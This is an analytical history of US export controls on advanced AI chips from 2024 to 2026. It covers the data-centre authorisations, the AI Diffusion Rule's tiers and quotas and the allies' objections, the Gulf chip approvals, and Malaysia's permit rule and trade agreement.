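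BIS loosened its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026 by moving it from D:4 to A:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Emirati government and approved companies can now buy AI chips without individual licences, but other Emirati buyers still need them. BIS described the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. Nineteen years earlier, it had proposed a list of diversion hubs, and the UAE was the presumed target.

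### Approval for a whole data centre

In September 2024 BIS announced a standard procedure for this sort of bargain. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed a data centre to apply to become a "validated end user" if it was in a country outside D:5 to which chip exports required a licence. Once BIS had approved the data centre, suppliers could ship chips to it without applying for a new licence each time.

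The operator had to list current and potential customers, disclose ties to blacklisted organisations, explain its security and how much computing power different uses would require, and agree to on-site reviews. Its government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe, so a well-run company could be rejected for diplomatic reasons. A committee led by the Commerce Department, with members from State, Defense and Energy, decided on applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

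Approval came with conditions, which could include a limit on the computing power the data centre supplied to countries of concern. BIS could therefore use the scheme to restrict remote access, which the October 2023 rule had mostly not restricted. The operator had to report twice a year which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could move chips between its own approved sites but could not pass them to another company in the same country.

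### Why Singapore and Malaysia became attractive

The scheme was open only to data centres in countries where the chips needed a licence, so one in Singapore or Malaysia could not apply and had no reason to. A Malaysian operator without a Chinese parent company could buy as many H100s as its suppliers would sell, and did not have to show BIS a customer list or admit American inspectors. Washington could therefore know more about an approved data centre in Abu Dhabi than about one in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

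Singapore and Malaysia also had legitimate reasons to buy chips. Technology companies used Singapore as a regional headquarters and distribution centre, and the Malaysian state of Johor had land and electricity for data centres that Singapore had trouble accommodating. A smuggler could hide an order among many legitimate ones, and a Chinese company could rent computing power from nearby data centres without bringing chips into China. The October 2023 rule made these advantages more valuable by adding paperwork and delays for chip buyers in the Gulf.

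Officials had to decide whether to require licences in two friendly states as well, which would burden ordinary buyers who far outnumbered any smugglers. Even then, the trade might not stop, because if BIS added Malaysia alone, traders could use India or Thailand instead. C4ADS (2026) later identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Of the three transit countries, only Vietnam was in a country group that required licences, and some of its shipments may have preceded the requirement. In January 2025 BIS tried to prevent such rerouting by extending licence requirements to most of the world.

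## January to May 2025: chip quotas for most of the world and the allies' objections

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for AI chips going to any country, with exemptions for 18 close allies and quotas for nearly all others. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

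The quotas never blocked a shipment, but the rule still matters because it was the most thorough attempt to take away smugglers' choice of transit country and it upset allies that earlier chip controls had not restricted.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS used two lists. The older one contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule changed little for them. The new list contained the United States and 18 others: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Commentators called the countries on the new list the first tier, those on the older list the third, and all others the second.

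The second tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Switzerland and Mexico, as well as 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27. The rule changed the terms for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had needed licences since 2023, while the licence requirement was new for most of the others. Israel, which had been exempt in 2023, now had a quota.

BIS said it chose the first-tier countries because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. The tiers did not rank countries by smuggling risk. Taiwan was in the first tier, although some of the chips on sale in Shenzhen in 2023 had come through companies registered in Taiwan. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the second, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May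 Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, considered the smuggling risk in all four low. Both are researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and broadly supported the idea of tiers.

A company could buy chips without a licence only if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters were all in first-tier countries. It also had to certify that it would not pass the chips to anyone outside the tier without permission from BIS. It could not rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models, which BIS defined as those that take at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The rule separately restricted exports of such models' weights, unless the developer had published them.

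### How many chips a second-tier country could buy

Every second-tier country got the same quota, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a more exact figure of 49,901 from the think tank CSIS. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta. Because BIS measured the quota in computing power, it would cover fewer chips as chips became more powerful.

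An exporter had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order, so that nobody could reserve part of a quota without a real sale. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its limit and then refuse further applications. Chips that broke, got lost or moved elsewhere no longer counted towards the limit. If a government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could up to double that country's quota.

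The quota applied only to ordinary licences, however, and buyers had several other ways to get chips:

| Route for a second-tier country | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Counted against the quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country through 2027 | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
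| National authorisation | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal authorisation | 7% of a company's AI computing power in any one country, 25% outside the first tier altogether | Depends on the company | No |

The small-order exemption was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The exemption covered only direct sales to the chips' owner, not sales through distributors.

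But a smuggler could have set up thirty shell companies, each ordering 1,700 H100s, and bought 51,000 in one year, more than the national quota for three years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out this weakness and proposed lowering the limit per buyer to around 300 H100s.

Larger buyers could apply for one of two authorisations, which BIS created by splitting the data-centre scheme of September 2024. The national authorisation was open to companies from any country outside the third tier. BIS set the limits for this authorisation so that an approved company's data centres would stay about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models. By 2027 one approved Indian company could have held 320,000 H100s in India, over six times as many as the quota allowed all unapproved Indian buyers combined. The national quota therefore did less to limit India's computing power than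 to encourage big Indian companies to accept American security requirements.

The universal authorisation let companies with headquarters in the first tier, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, build data centres almost anywhere outside the third tier with a single approval. They still had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new one. An American company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep the equivalent of at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 outside the first tier, including at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

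BIS also let private manufacturers and warehouses in the second tier handle chips without using up a quota, so that companies could keep assembling servers in places such as Malaysia and Mexico. Each site had to keep a record of incoming and outgoing chips and update it at least every six months.

### Why BIS wanted quotas everywhere

After the United States restricted chip sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling moved to Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected smugglers to move again if Washington next restricted Malaysia and Thailand, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force another round of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly noted that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries. It argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips were going and who would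 use them.

The new rule would also have ended the freedom of non-Chinese middlemen in third countries to buy chips directly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explained that such companies would need vetting or a licence that counted towards a quota.

A quota also limits the damage when vetting fails. An official who cannot recognise a front company can still stop issuing licences once a country reaches 50,000 H100s. This protection was incomplete, because small orders fell outside the quota and BIS depended on owners to report lost chips truthfully. Smugglers could also have moved to the 18 first-tier countries and set up companies there, but they would have faced stronger customs services, and buyers' certifications would have made it riskier to lie about the chips' destination.

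The administration's other main argument was that it could use access to chips to obtain better security abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) traces this idea to the agreement with G42, the Emirati AI company. Officials considered the deal a success, but it had taken months to negotiate and they could not do the same for every company and country, so the authorisations offered standard terms instead. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the method as restricting everybody first, then relaxing the restrictions for operators that agree to track and report their chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could also double its country's quota by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts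 with those of the United States.

Besides curbing smuggling, the Biden administration wanted the rule to keep the largest data centres, and the most powerful models trained in them, in the United States and a few allied countries. BIS argued that exporting advanced AI carried some risk of theft even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country had good controls. This helps explain why countries with little smuggling, such as Poland, had quotas.

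The rule had support from both parties. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in *The Wall Street Journal*. In April 2025, CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but advised the government to demand no more than it could enforce. It also noted substantial concern among international partners about the rule's complexity.

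### What companies stood to lose

Nvidia sold more chips abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025), and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle, which sells cloud computing. Nvidia said publicly that the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide and would control technology already common in gaming computers. Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 per cent.

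Glueck did not show how he calculated the 80 per cent, and he was writing about a draft, eight days before BIS released the final text. The published limits make such a large loss hard to believe. First-tier buyers could still order without a quota, and approved companies could install hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence. BIS also allowed exports of chips not designed or marketed for data centres to most of the world without a licence, which addresses much of Nvidia's complaint about gaming computers.

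Glueck considered the draft's exemption for small orders almost useless to cloud companies, whereas Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the final one allowed more chips than research and small businesses typically needed. They were considering different customers. A university could do a lot with 1,700 H100s, but a cloud company serving a whole country might need many more and would then have to seek an authorisation.

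Even supporters thought some limits would reduce American companies' sales for little benefit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended dropping the 7 per cent limit on how much computing power a trusted company could put in one second-tier country. The company would already have met the security requirements, and the 25 per cent limit would still have kept most of its chips in the United States and close allies.

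Companies complained about the paperwork as much as the quotas. Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and said officials had drafted it in secret. Glueck objected that the universal authorisation required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding standard for sensitive US government data that most commercial data centres had no reason to meet. He also complained that the industry had no chance to comment before the rule became final.

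The White House said officials had discussed the issues with companies, members of Congress and foreign governments for ten months. Both accounts can be true, since officials can hold private discussions without opening a draft to public comment. BIS invited public comments after releasing the rule and gave companies 120 days to comply, twice the time allowed in the draft Glueck had seen.

Defenders argued more convincingly that some buyers would have had less paperwork. A data-centre company in Abu Dhabi already needed licences and could have replaced many of them with a single authorisation. But a company in Warsaw or Singapore that had been buying chips without a licence would not have benefited. The government would also have had more work, because BIS would have had to process applications from most of the world, keep a running total for each country and check the security of large data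 centres. Delays had already frustrated Gulf buyers who were entitled to a presumption of approval, and second-tier buyers had reason to fear the same.

### What the allies objected to

On the day of the announcement, two senior commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded for the European Commission that they were concerned about restrictions on selected EU countries and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that letting Europeans buy chips without limits would serve US economic and security interests. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry group, complained that the rule treated NATO allies unequally and could create tension between the United States and Europe.

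India and Israel also complained about their exclusion from the first tier, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. India's grievance was practical, because it was large enough to reach its quota quickly. Switzerland and Poland were less likely to need 50,000 H100s for ordinary buyers, but they too now ranked below countries they considered their equals. Singapore was a friendly state with a large legitimate trade in chips, but vendors in Shenzhen had already named it as a source, so the security case for checking shipments was stronger there than in Poland or Switzerland.

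Defenders replied that the limits would affect few countries. The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to affect mainly the handful of second-tier countries that both wanted to build very large data centres and were able to. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

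These replies addressed the number of chips, but the allies were largely objecting to their rank. Even a Polish minister who never expected Poland to reach its quota could resent a rule that ranked it below Spain and Italy. Washington could double a second-tier country's quota, but BIS had no stated procedure for promoting it to the first tier. Cold War law, by contrast, had offered neutral countries a route to the same treatment as allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the United States to make promotion an explicit part of future negotiations, partly because countries in the Global South might otherwise conclude that Washington meant to exclude them permanently.

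The EU also objected to how the rule divided its members, putting ten in the first tier and seventeen in the second. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the parliament argued that this division challenged the EU's single market and endangered its common approach to AI.

The division would have affected ordinary business. A German company with no foreign parent could have bought H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but a Polish company building next door could not have used the same exemption because its headquarters were in Warsaw. The German company would also have needed permission from BIS to sell its used servers to the Polish one, even though EU law treats the sale as trade within one market.

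Defenders of the tiers had little reply to this objection, and two of them, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, recommended moving the whole EU into the first tier. EU members enforce export controls through their own authorities, so the United States may reasonably judge each country's controls separately, but the tiers did not closely match the quality of enforcement. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in the second tier and Italy was in the first, although the European Court of Auditors later found that Baltic customs offices demanded more documents for sanctioned goods than Italian ones did. A quota on Poland alone would also have been difficult to check, because customs officers do not routinely inspect goods travelling from Germany to Poland.

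### Whether buyers would turn to China

Critics also warned that restricted countries would buy from China instead. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, predicted that the framework would hand China most of the world's advanced AI installations. In January he added that Chinese companies could use the sales to catch up with American ones. Drones offered a precedent, since Chinese models had arguably spread around the world after the United States limited its own exports (Breaking Defense, 2025).

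This was the companies' most serious objection because, if they were right, the rule would have damaged American security as well as sales. A country that built its data centres around Huawei chips would have less reason to follow US rules later, and its purchases would help Huawei develop better chips.

The Biden administration replied that China had too few advanced chips to export. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western chips for its own use. Officials concluded that the United States could make demands of buyers as long as Chinese demand exceeded Chinese supply. Drones were a poor comparison here, because China could manufacture them in huge numbers.

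For early 2025, the administration had the better argument. A Malaysian company that was refused 20,000 H100s could not have ordered equivalent chips from Huawei, because Huawei had little to spare. But the critics were also talking about later years, when buyers' ability to turn to China would depend on how quickly Chinese production grew. The administration's own reasoning implied that its leverage might not last. If Chinese companies could eventually fill large foreign orders, each year of strict quotas would make the quotas harder to maintain.

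Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, suggested that a group of second-tier countries could also respond together by pursuing a "Third Way", and that this might prove more disruptive. No country had to make such a choice in 2025, because none reached a quota. The licence requirements that BIS imposed on five partner countries in November 2026 tested more directly how such countries would respond.

### May 2025: the decision not to enforce the rule

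On 13 May, Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration had thus adopted the objections that companies had raised to the regulation and allies to their ranking.

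BIS promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the old rule until November 2026. The idea remained unpopular in the meantime. While planning new AI export rules in 2026, the Commerce Department denied reports that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

The administration still treated smuggling as a problem. On the same day, it published advice for companies on recognising diversion and warned of possible consequences if American chips were used to train or run Chinese AI models. It also warned industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. The critics had argued that the United States should keep foreign buyers away from Huawei by selling to them freely. The administration now planned to follow that approach and also make Huawei's chips legally risky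 to use.

The episode is good evidence that ranking allies in itself harms relations with them. The Commission objected before any European buyer had lost a chip, and the next US administration cited the offence as a reason to drop the rule. The episode is much weaker evidence of how serious the harm was. The allies knew that a new president would soon decide whether to keep the rule, so they had good reason to complain promptly and little reason to do anything more drastic. If the rule had stayed, they might have negotiated larger quotas and lost interest, or they might have cooperated less on other controls. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared that Japan and the Netherlands would delay new limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China if Washington restricted its closest allies too. Both countries were in the Diffusion Rule's first tier, so how they would react to being restricted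 remained unknown.

This history does not show whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling, because they were never enforced. Traders never had to look for a country with room left in its quota, and shell companies never had to test the small-order exemption. Any change in smuggling later in 2025 is therefore not evidence of the quotas' effect.

Even the four months before the May deadline are not a fair test, because BIS had announced limits it was not yet enforcing, which gave smugglers a reason to buy early. In April, Anthropic warned that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries, and CNAS warned that even short pauses in controls could lead to stockpiling. An increase in orders from Southeast Asia that spring could therefore have been a response to the coming quotas, a sign that existing controls were too weak, or a result of more data-centre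 construction.

The October 2023 licence requirements stayed in force, so Gulf buyers still needed licences and most Malaysian buyers still did not. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that by May the administration appeared ready to restrict Malaysia and Thailand separately, and they expected smugglers to respond by moving to another country.

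## May to December 2025: bargains with individual partner states

After dropping the worldwide quotas in May 2025, the Trump administration dealt with partner states one at a time. It promised chips to the Gulf monarchies, drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, and got Malaysia to sign a trade agreement promising to follow American export controls. In countries where chips still needed no licence, the job of spotting smugglers fell mainly to the companies that sold them.

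### Guidance for sellers

The three guidance documents that BIS published on 13 May added no licence requirement for any country, but they could still oblige a company to apply for a licence under the older controls that depend on what the seller knows. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explained that the guidance gives exporters this "knowledge". BIS had now told the whole industry what to look for, so a server maker supplying a Malaysian cloud company could less easily say that it had no reason to ask what the company's Chinese customers were training.

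Many of the warning signs came from earlier guidance about simpler chips going to Russia and Iran, according to Miller & Chevalier, another law firm. Two examples are a buyer that has no online presence and a buyer whose address is often associated with shell companies. A careful smuggler can avoid both by setting up a website and renting an office. The guidance probably had more effect on sellers, who now ran a greater legal risk if they ignored an obvious front company.

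### Chips for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licences since 2023, so Washington could offer them easier access to chips in return for security promises. President Trump toured the Gulf in the week the quotas ended, and the visit produced a series of multibillion-dollar AI agreements. On 15 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, signed an agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. American companies planned to supply the two countries with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia was to start by supplying 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company.

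These announcements did not give anyone permission to ship, and the United States took six months to approve sales to Humain and to G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese equipment and investments to work with Microsoft. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, released on 19 November 2025, allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The American Bazaar, a news site, put the value at an estimated $1 billion.

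A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each approval covered more computing power than the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a whole country buy under ordinary licences through 2027. A GB300 can draw about 1,400 watts, so 35,000 of them need roughly 50 megawatts for the processors. That is about 1 per cent of the power planned for the Emirati campus, so G42 would need many more licences.

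The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department's statement did not specify them. BIS was still discussing them with the companies and promised to monitor compliance. Outsiders could not tell from the statement whether G42 had to name its customers, limit how much computing power it rented to Chinese companies or admit American inspectors. By contrast, BIS had published the disclosure and reporting rules for operators under the data-centre scheme of September 2024.

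Supporters saw the approvals as a way to gain influence. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described them as a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating AI exports elsewhere. Approving chips in batches supports this view. A buyer that has received 1 per cent of what it wants has a strong reason to keep its promises, and Washington can refuse the next batch without recovering the last one. However, the six-month wait meant that a company could end up paying for a data centre it couldn't use if it built one before its licence arrived.

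The approvals, which The American Bazaar called a reversal of earlier policy, also created a new diversion risk. Physical smuggling is probably the lesser worry, because inspectors can count tens of thousands of chips at a few large, known sites more easily than they can trace small orders through a chain of resellers. Remote access is harder to police. If G42 or Humain rented a large cluster to a Chinese developer, that one customer could get more computing power than most smugglers could deliver.

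BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured country group in July 2026, which suggests the administration was satisfied with the arrangement. The move is weak evidence about whether chips were being diverted, since the same administration had negotiated the deal and wanted it to succeed. The Gulf agreements clearly gave Washington the power to attach conditions to each large order, which it could not do with most buyers in Malaysia.

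### The threat to Malaysia and Thailand

The United States had begun by asking Malaysia for help. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States wanted his country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips entering it. Singapore had recently charged three men with fraud over servers sent on to Malaysia, so American officials had reason to wonder where such servers ended up.

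Malaysia could not easily answer because its Strategic Trade Act did not give officials a list of who had bought the chips that stayed in the country. In December 2026, Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the importers' names because Malaysia still lacked proper records of them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

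On 4 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The rule was meant to keep Chinese buyers from getting Nvidia's chips through intermediaries in the two countries. The draft could still change, according to sources quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). US-headquartered companies could have kept supplying chips without special authorisation for several months, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. This exemption would have let the big American cloud companies continue building without a sudden stop. The restriction would have first affected smaller resellers, which smugglers mostly relied on.

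Officials planned to publish the rule together with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule, according to the Malay Mail (2025). This made political sense because the administration could tell most countries they were free of the quotas while showing Congress that it was acting against smuggling in the two countries under most suspicion. But traders could still have moved to another country.

BIS did not issue the rule in 2025. The Commerce Department then drafted a much broader rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew the draft in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. BIS did not carry out the planned pairing until November 2026, when it also restricted three other countries.

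### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, ten days after the Bloomberg report, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its own control, effective immediately. Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit.

The ministry used an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act, which has a "catch-all" provision in Section 12. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the provision lets the ministry regulate goods that are not on Malaysia's control list if someone knows or reasonably believes that they may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Another firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners, says the directive covers chips above set performance levels, computers and components that contain them, and certain information-security equipment.

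Accounts differ on when Malaysia requires a permit or advance notice. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported the ministry as saying that all exports and transit of the chips would require a permit. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) said that anyone planning to handle the chips must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. But Rahmat Lim & Partners say the 30-day notice is required only if the exporter knows or believes that the chips may go to a restricted use. The Star gives the same condition when it explains Section 12.

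The difference matters a great deal for enforcement. If every shipment needs a permit, a customs officer can stop a crate of H100s that lacks one without proving anything about the buyer. If the duty depends on what the exporter believes, the officer has to show that the exporter suspected a restricted use, which a smuggler is unlikely to admit. The link to weapons of mass destruction is a further problem, because a trader could send servers to a Chinese online retailer, break American law in doing so, and argue that nobody involved was thinking about weapons.

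Even on the broad reading, the rule applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia, so it does not cover remote access. It also depends on honest cargo descriptions or inspections, because a smuggler who labels servers as ordinary computer parts will not apply for a permit.

The rule nevertheless gave Malaysian officials their own legal ground for stopping at least some suspicious shipments. Before July 2025 they had lacked this power, and an American official who learned of such a shipment in Port Klang could only ask them to stop it as a favour.

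### Did the threat produce the rule?

The timing suggests that the American plan prompted Malaysia's directive. Free Malaysia Today noted that the ministry acted after the reports about the plan, and the gap was only ten days. The directive also covered exactly the goods that concerned Washington. Baker McKenzie linked it to worries that traders were using Malaysia as a hub to get around US controls. In 2010, by contrast, Malaysia passed a broad export-control law before the American sanctions act that supposedly prompted it.

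Ten days would have been enough to write a directive under an existing law, but Malaysian officials may have started earlier. They had known since at least March that the United States wanted them to watch Nvidia shipments, and the case in Singapore had drawn attention to Malaysia. They were also in much larger talks over a threatened US tariff of 24 per cent on Malaysian goods, and a quick concession on chips could help in those talks whether or not BIS finished its draft. American pressure very probably caused the rule, but the July draft may have affected only its timing.

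It is less certain whether the concession helped Malaysia. The United States did not impose the licence requirement for another sixteen months. The permit rule may have persuaded officials to wait, but they could also have held back because of the trade talks or opposition from chip companies. On 17 November 2026, The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reported that the country would face licence requirements after all because of diversion, the same problem Malaysia's rule was supposed to address.

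### Export controls in a trade agreement

On 26 October 2025, Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur. Most of the agreement concerns tariffs and market access, but Article 5.2 would have committed Malaysia to far more on export controls than the July directive did.

Its first paragraph requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process. Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls or "backfill", which means selling restricted buyers the goods that American companies are no longer allowed to sell them. The second paragraph requires Malaysia, as far as its own law allows, to cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with anyone on the US blacklists, including the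 Entity List and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists.

The first paragraph would have closed the gap in the permit rule for AI chips. American controls on China also cover civilian buyers, so a Malaysian law aligned with them would have let customs officers stop an H100 without any evidence about weapons. The text does not specify whether "in force" covers only controls in force on the day of signing or also later ones. If it includes later controls, Malaysia would have had to adopt rules that the United States had not yet written, including those of November 2026 on rented computing power.

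In return, the United States promised little on export controls. If it determined that Malaysia was cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when applying its own controls. The Cold War law on neutral countries had been more generous, at least on paper, because it made better treatment mandatory. The 2025 agreement would not have prevented BIS from imposing a licence requirement on Malaysia, even if Malaysia had done everything asked of it.

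Malaysia's main reward was a lower tariff. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), MITI warned that without the agreement, exports would face a tariff of 24 per cent or higher, and none would be exempt from the 19 per cent rate Malaysia had negotiated. The United States was Malaysia's largest export market, buying goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit in 2024. Semiconductors made up 56.2 billion ringgit of that, and Washington was considering separate tariffs on them. With so much trade at risk, a government might accept an export-control clause that it would have refused outside a trade deal.

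### The argument over sovereignty

Malaysian critics attacked the agreement as soon as its text came out. An article on a Malaysian blog (Hector, 2025) argued that Article 5.1 ended the country's long-held non-alignment policy by obliging it to copy American sanctions, and that Article 5.2 deepened the commitment. Others called the agreement rushed and lopsided, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). They objected especially to a "poison pill" clause that let Washington terminate the agreement if Malaysia made a trade deal with another country, such as China, that endangered essential American interests.

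MITI replied that the agreement did not require Malaysia to follow US sanctions. It said Article 5.2 only committed Malaysia to cooperate on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, and pointed out that the Strategic Trade Act already regulated trade in those goods.

Both sides stretched the text, but the critics had the better case on export controls. Article 5.1 covers import restrictions, such as tariffs and quotas. It lets Malaysia negotiate a timetable and limits the duty to a "shared" economic or security concern, so it falls well short of an order to copy every American sanction. The ministry's account of Article 5.2 leaves out the demand to align with all unilateral American export controls. The phrase about Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process" lets the country decide how to write its rules, but is much harder to read as letting it decide whether to have them.

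China's commerce ministry also told Malaysia in November 2025 that it had serious concerns about the agreement. Malaysia could hardly ignore them, because China was its largest trading partner and the obvious target of any export controls Malaysia copied from the United States. The 2025 permit rule had been easier to defend to China and at home, because Malaysia had issued it under its own law and could present it as a measure against weapons proliferation.

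The dispute ended without the clause being tested. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, which removed the legal basis for the threat that had led Malaysia to negotiate. Johari, by then trade minister, declared the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). RANE noted that neither government had sent a formal notice of termination by mid-March, so the agreement's status remained unclear. But it could take effect only after both sides certified that their legal procedures were complete, and Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Article 5.2 therefore seems never to have been binding.

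The episode shows a weakness in offering tariff relief in exchange for export controls. A country that adopts controls because it fears tariffs has less reason to keep the controls once the tariffs end. Malaysia's permit rule was less exposed to this problem because it did not depend on the agreement. Cambodia signed a similar trade deal with the United States in the same month as Malaysia, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026.

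### Promoting American AI abroad

The administration made threats, but it also wanted to make American technology easier to buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days, and the department launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The programme invites groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and other hardware with data, models, cybersecurity and applications. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, chiefly China.

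A group whose package the government selects may get diplomatic support, referrals for federal financing and priority in export-licence reviews, though priority does not guarantee approval, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2025 faster licensing could help buyers in Saudi Arabia but not most buyers in Malaysia, who did not yet need licences. A new licence requirement makes the programme more attractive because it creates a delay that priority review is meant to shorten.

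The packages could reduce diversion if a known American company runs the data centre, since it can watch for suspicious customers and has a lot to lose from a violation. They would do less if the company only delivers the equipment. The programme could not have influenced smuggling in 2025. The department did not invite proposals until April 2026, and had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

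### Pax Silica

In the year's last initiative, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. In the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on protecting sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology.

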